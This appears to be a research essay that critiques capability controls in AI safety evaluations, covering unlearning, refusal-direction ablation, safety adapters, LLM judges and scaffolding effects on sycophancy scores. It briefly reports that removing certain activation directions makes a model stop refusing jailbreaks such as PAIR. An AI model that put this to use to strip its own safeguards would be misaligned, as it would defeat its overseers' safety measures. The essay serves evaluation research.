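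The scores can't show what happened to ordinary biology or computer security. The paper describes the goal of WMDP as removing hazardous knowledge while preserving neighbouring fields such as general biology and programming, but calls MMLU only a "sanity check". If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, a model could lose 38 points on six of them and nothing on the other 51, and its average would fall by only 4 points, as it did for BS-S. This is a real possibility, since studies that tested harmless topics near the target have found large losses on them even when the MMLU score held steady.

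Reporting separate scores for MMLU's college biology and computer security questions, as Zhu and colleagues did, would have taken almost no extra work and done much to settle the question.

The paper's controls are better on another benchmark, TOFU, in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The utility score covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so it includes both near and far controls. Li and colleagues also had a model retrained without the unwanted facts, which shows what ideal forgetting would look like. When a small Llama model had to forget 10% of the authors, BS-S scored 0.59 on forgetting and 0.63 on utility, compared with 0.58 and 0.71 for the retrained model. The BS-S model therefore forgot roughly as much as it should have, but it lost utility that retraining preserved. Because the utility score combines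 near and far controls into one number, readers can't tell which of them account for the loss.

### A control that tests too little

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, asked whether refusal depends on one direction in a model's activations or several. They trained a Llama model to refuse jailbreaks and found the main directions in which training had shifted its activations. Then they removed individual directions while the model ran. Removing the dominant direction stopped the model from refusing at all. When they removed one of the smaller directions instead, the model stopped refusing jailbreaks made with a technique called PAIR but could still refuse other kinds.

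Those other jailbreaks are a good near control, and they support the claim that the smaller direction has a specific function. The control for general ability is much weaker. Pan and colleagues measured perplexity on the answers in the Alpaca dataset. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a lower value means that the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Version of the model | Perplexity on Alpaca answers |
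| --- | --- |
| Original | 7.10 |
| After supervised safety training | 6.59 |
| Same, without the dominant direction | 7.04 |
| Same, without the PAIR direction | 7.32 |
| Same, without most of the smaller directions | 7.23 |
| After preference training instead | 8.42 |

The right baseline for the three removals is the safety-trained model, not the original. Removing the PAIR direction raised perplexity from 6.59 to 7.32, so the model gave each token of the answers about 10% less probability on average. That is enough to rule out a collapse into gibberish, but it is weak evidence about reasoning or factual knowledge, partly because the model only assigned probabilities to existing answers and never had to write its own.

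The first two rows are another reason for caution. Safety training improved perplexity, but learning to refuse jailbreaks is unlikely to have made the model more capable. Perplexity also depends on how closely a model's style matches the text. Pan and colleagues interpret the perplexity of 8.42 after preference training as a larger loss of general ability. That may be right, but the model had also learned to prefer answers written by other models, so its style may have moved away from Alpaca's.

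The paper does report tests of the trained models on harmless prompts from a benchmark called OR-Bench. The score for answering these fell from 0.957 to 0.881 in the supervised model that had seen the most jailbreaks, a side effect of safety training that perplexity might not have revealed. The paper's tables don't give this score for the versions with directions removed.

A better test would run the safety-trained model on GSM8K and MMLU with and without each direction, and repeat this with a random direction as a placebo. This requires no further training.

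### Forgetting and capability on different scales

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied why some facts survive unlearning. Using prompts about Harry Potter and American senators, they scored how closely the names in each prompt were connected to the rest of the subject. They compared two unlearning methods: WHP, which trains the model to give generic text in place of the unwanted facts, and GA+KL, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text. Models still recalled well-connected facts more often than isolated ones after WHP, but less often after GA+KL.

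General damage can't easily explain that reversal, so the main finding doesn't depend much on the control. The control matters for a different claim in an appendix, where Shah and colleagues list the general capability each model kept, as a percentage of the original, next to the fall in recall in percentage points. They conclude in the caption that the models are "meaningfully unlearned rather than merely damaged".

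For the largest model and the senators, the table lists the share of capability kept after WHP (95.2%) next to the fall in recall (5 points). Because these figures are on different scales, they can make it look as if the model forgot something and kept nearly everything else. The main text gives recall as 55.5% before WHP and 50.6% after, so the model kept 91.2% of its recall, compared with 95.2% of its capability, and both losses are small.

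Calculating D requires the original score on the general test, which the table omits. Suppose the test measured accuracy and the original score was 80%. Keeping 95.2% of that score would mean a drop to about 76.2%.

| WHP, largest model, senators | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall of senators (reported) | 55.5% | 50.6% | −4.9 | −0.20 |
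| General test (invented starting score) | 80% | 76.2% | −3.8 | −0.22 |
| D | | | −1.1 | +0.03 |

D is close to zero (the +0.03 comes from unrounded values) and its sign depends on the scale, so general damage could explain the whole fall. Shah and colleagues describe the evidence more accurately in their main text, where they say that WHP barely suppresses the largest models on this subject.

The caption is much easier to defend for GA+KL. Recall fell to 29.4%, which is 53% of its original level, and a 5% general loss can't account for a drop that large. Most of the other drops in the table are also large, between 18 and 42 points.

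The table has two further problems. It gives one capability figure per model for two unlearning methods, so readers can't see how much damage each method did. It also labels the falls of 5 and 27 points as falls in recall on direct questions, which implies a gap of 22 points between the methods. But another table puts that recall at 30.3% after WHP and 19.7% after GA+KL, a gap of about 11 points.

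To settle the WHP case, Shah and colleagues could report general scores before and after applying each method. They could also add questions in the same style about politicians the model was not meant to forget. GA+KL started from a model that had received extra training on the subject, so comparing the result with a copy that had only that extra training would show whether the unlearning itself caused the drop in general scores.

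### Averages that hide damage

In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images as well as text. Safety training usually affects every answer a model gives, including those already safe. SafeRI instead adds a small detector that reads the model's activations as it writes, and extra parameters that switch on only when the answer seems about to become unsafe. The researchers compared this with keeping the extra parameters on all the time and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

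| Qwen3.5-9B | Average of five safety tests | Average of three general tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| Extra parameters always on | 89.41 | 60.44 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 |

The average scores of SafeRI and DPO are only 0.03 points apart on safety but almost 23 points apart on the general tests. Ma and colleagues report both averages, so readers can see that the DPO model gained 2.3 points in safety but lost a third of its general score.

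The loss in general ability also casts doubt on the safety gain. Several of the safety tests count any answer without harmful help as a success, so a model could score well on them because it had become bad at understanding images. Refusal probably doesn't explain most of the general loss. The safety tests include a version of XSTest with 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and the DPO model handled about 59 of the 450 wrongly. Even if all 59 errors were refusals of safe prompts, the model refused under a quarter of the safe prompts, although they are written to sound dangerous. Yet its score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary questions about images, fell from 79.3 to 49.3. Counting refused and incoherent answers on the general tests would show more reliably how much of the loss came from refusal.

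SafeRI's own averages hide something too. On the smallest Qwen model, its general average rose by 1.2 points:

| Qwen3.5-2B | Original | SafeRI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMBench (multiple choice) | 64.36 | 73.37 | +9.01 |
| MM-Vet (written answers) | 70.76 | 66.14 | −4.62 |
| BLINK (multiple choice) | 48.03 | 47.13 | −0.90 |
| Average | 61.05 | 62.21 | +1.16 |

Two of the three scores fell, but a large gain on the third, MMBench, outweighed the losses. The gain is puzzling because SafeRI changes the model only when its detector is triggered. Either the detector switched on the extra parameters during many harmless questions, or something else differed between the runs. Ma and colleagues analyse what triggered the detector on two of the safety tests, and the same analysis on MMBench would probably explain the gain. They warn that the averages hide variation between tests, which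 readers can check because every score is published.

They also chose the detector's threshold using several of the tests they report results on, including MM-Vet. They chose how many steps the extra parameters stay on through a similar comparison, in which 8 steps gave a general average of 67.64 and 4 steps gave 65.00. As with Zhu and colleagues' unlearning settings, this probably makes the control results look slightly better than they should.

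Averaging across models can hide effects, just as averaging across tests can. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with and without scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work into several steps. On the same sycophancy test questions, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Averaging the two changes would have shown almost no effect.

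### A judge that misreads broken answers

A control can't make a comparison valid if the sensitive score itself is wrong. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, judged the responses. One training set was ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions for schools, where the correct response is a single letter.

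| Fine-tuned on ARC | Accuracy on ARC (%) | Responses judged harmful (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2 → 86.9 | 27.0 → 48.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.4 → 91.0 | 6.8 → 35.8 |

The larger model appeared about five times as harmful after a small amount of training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the responses, they found that models trained on ARC often replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, as if answering a multiple-choice question, and that Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. In their view, these labels reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety.

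Accuracy on ARC could not have revealed the problem, because it rose in both models. ARC measures whether a model can produce single letters, which the training had taught it to do. The useful control here is a set of harmless requests that call for written answers, as the safety test does.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a different check, the perplexity of the models' own responses under GPT-2, an older language model. For the smaller Qwen model, higher perplexity was associated with more responses judged harmful. They recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. This is a better use of perplexity than rating fixed answers, because it measures what the model wrote. It still misses some failures, such as a response that repeats one word a hundred times, which can have low perplexity because it is so predictable. Someone should therefore also read a sample of the responses.

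The same error can make a safety method look much more effective than it is. SafeLoRA adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning so that they interfere less with a model's earlier safety training. After training on ARC, its safest setting cut the smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful responses from 48.7% to 4.5%. After training on GSM8K, where the model writes out its solutions, it cut the rate from 8.5% to 6.6%. If most of the 48.7% were letter answers wrongly judged harmful, much of the 44-point drop may only mean that the model was writing sentences again. The 2-point drop is probably a better measure of SafeLoRA's effect on safety.

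Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider "safe" a more appropriate label for a meaningless letter, since the letter helps nobody do harm. But the letter doesn't show that the model would refuse, so counting incoherent responses separately is more informative than using either label. An evaluator can also test the judge by pairing the same requests with random letters. If Llama Guard labeled a third of those pairs unsafe, the 35.8% would be almost no evidence about the model.

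Simpler graders also fail. Gringras found that a keyword-based refusal classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. An earlier post about the same project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes a bug in the program that extracted multiple-choice answers, which produced a false 48-point gap on one benchmark. The scores looked normal enough to be accepted without anyone reading the responses.

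### Controls that rule out a simple explanation

Gringras also provides one of the better examples of control tasks in use. Five models answered the same questions with and without answer options. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

| Test | Change when the options were removed |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | +19.6 points |
| Social bias (BBQ) | +4.8 points |
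| Factual recall about AI (control) | −1.0 point |
| General knowledge (MMLU, control) | −9.2 points |

The score on TruthfulQA, a third safety test, also rose, by 5.7 points according to the earlier post. Neither control score rose, which counts against the explanation that the language model was a lenient judge and would have raised any score. With factual recall as the control, D is +20.6 points for sycophancy and +5.8 for social bias.

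Gringras preregistered the factual recall questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they didn't measure any safety property and kept them as a control. Because they went through the same procedure as the safety questions, they are a more useful control than a general score borrowed from another study.

The controls show that the change of format doesn't raise every score. They don't fully rule out a lenient judge, because removing the options also makes factual questions harder. A model can no longer guess among four answers or eliminate the wrong ones. Gringras cites an earlier study in which removing the options lowered accuracy by about 25 points on average. If it had the same effect on MMLU here, a judge that added 16 points to every score would have produced almost exactly the observed change of −9.2 points. That much leniency would more than account for the rise on social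 bias and would explain most of the rise on sycophancy. The judge could also be strict about facts and lenient about bias, since these require different judgements.

The change of −1.0 in factual recall was not statistically significant, but Gringras notes that the study doesn't establish equivalence either.

The earlier post argued that the controls made leniency hard to defend as an explanation for the gaps. The October 2026 version of the paper more cautiously attributes the gaps to the whole measurement procedure, not to a change in the models' underlying safety. The estimate for social bias also fell from 16.2 points in the post to 4.8 in the paper, while both control results stayed the same. Whatever the reason for the revision, the controls had not revealed a problem with the original estimate. They could detect a problem common to all the tests but not one confined to a single test.

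Using the same grader for both formats would settle most of this. Someone could rewrite each multiple-choice answer as a sentence and give it to the language model that judged the open-ended answers. People who don't know which format an answer came from could also grade a sample from each format.

The format test grew out of an unexpected result with map-reduce, a scaffold that splits a question among several copies of a model and combines their answers. Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. Gringras traced the process and found that the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered an open-ended question and the last step had to turn their replies back into a choice.

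Two ablations tested this explanation. In the first, three copies each saw the whole question and the scaffold combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without this scaffold, and on open-ended ones they gave 837 with it and 843 without. Combining answers therefore seems harmless. But as noted in the paper, this scaffold never splits the question, so it can't substitute for map-reduce. The second ablation kept map-reduce and put the options back, which makes it closer to the real procedure. According to the earlier post, this recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss, so the missing options explain much of it but perhaps not all.

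### Faults, symptoms and remedies

The table lists the faults found in these papers, how a reader can recognise each one, and what would fix it.

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far control only | The overall MMLU score is steady, and there are no scores for subjects near the target | Report neighbouring subjects separately and add new harmless questions on the same topic |
| Thin control | One measure, such as perplexity on fixed answers, represents all general ability | Add tests that use the same skills as the sensitive task |
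| Mismatched scales | One change is in percentage points and the other is a percentage of the original score | Give all four scores and calculate D on a single scale, then check it on another |
| One control result for several interventions | A single capability figure appears beside two or more methods | Run the control separately for each method |
| Averages that hide damage | The average barely moves while individual tests or models change in opposite directions | Publish every score and explain the large changes, including gains |
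| Settings chosen on the control | The researchers tuned the method on the tests that they report | Keep separate control tasks for the final comparison |
| Invalid grading | The harm rate jumps after training on very short answers, or responses look broken | Count incoherent responses separately, read a sample and test the judge on meaningless answers |
| Grader changes with the condition | The two conditions differ in both the task and the way of scoring it | Grade a sample from both conditions with the same grader |
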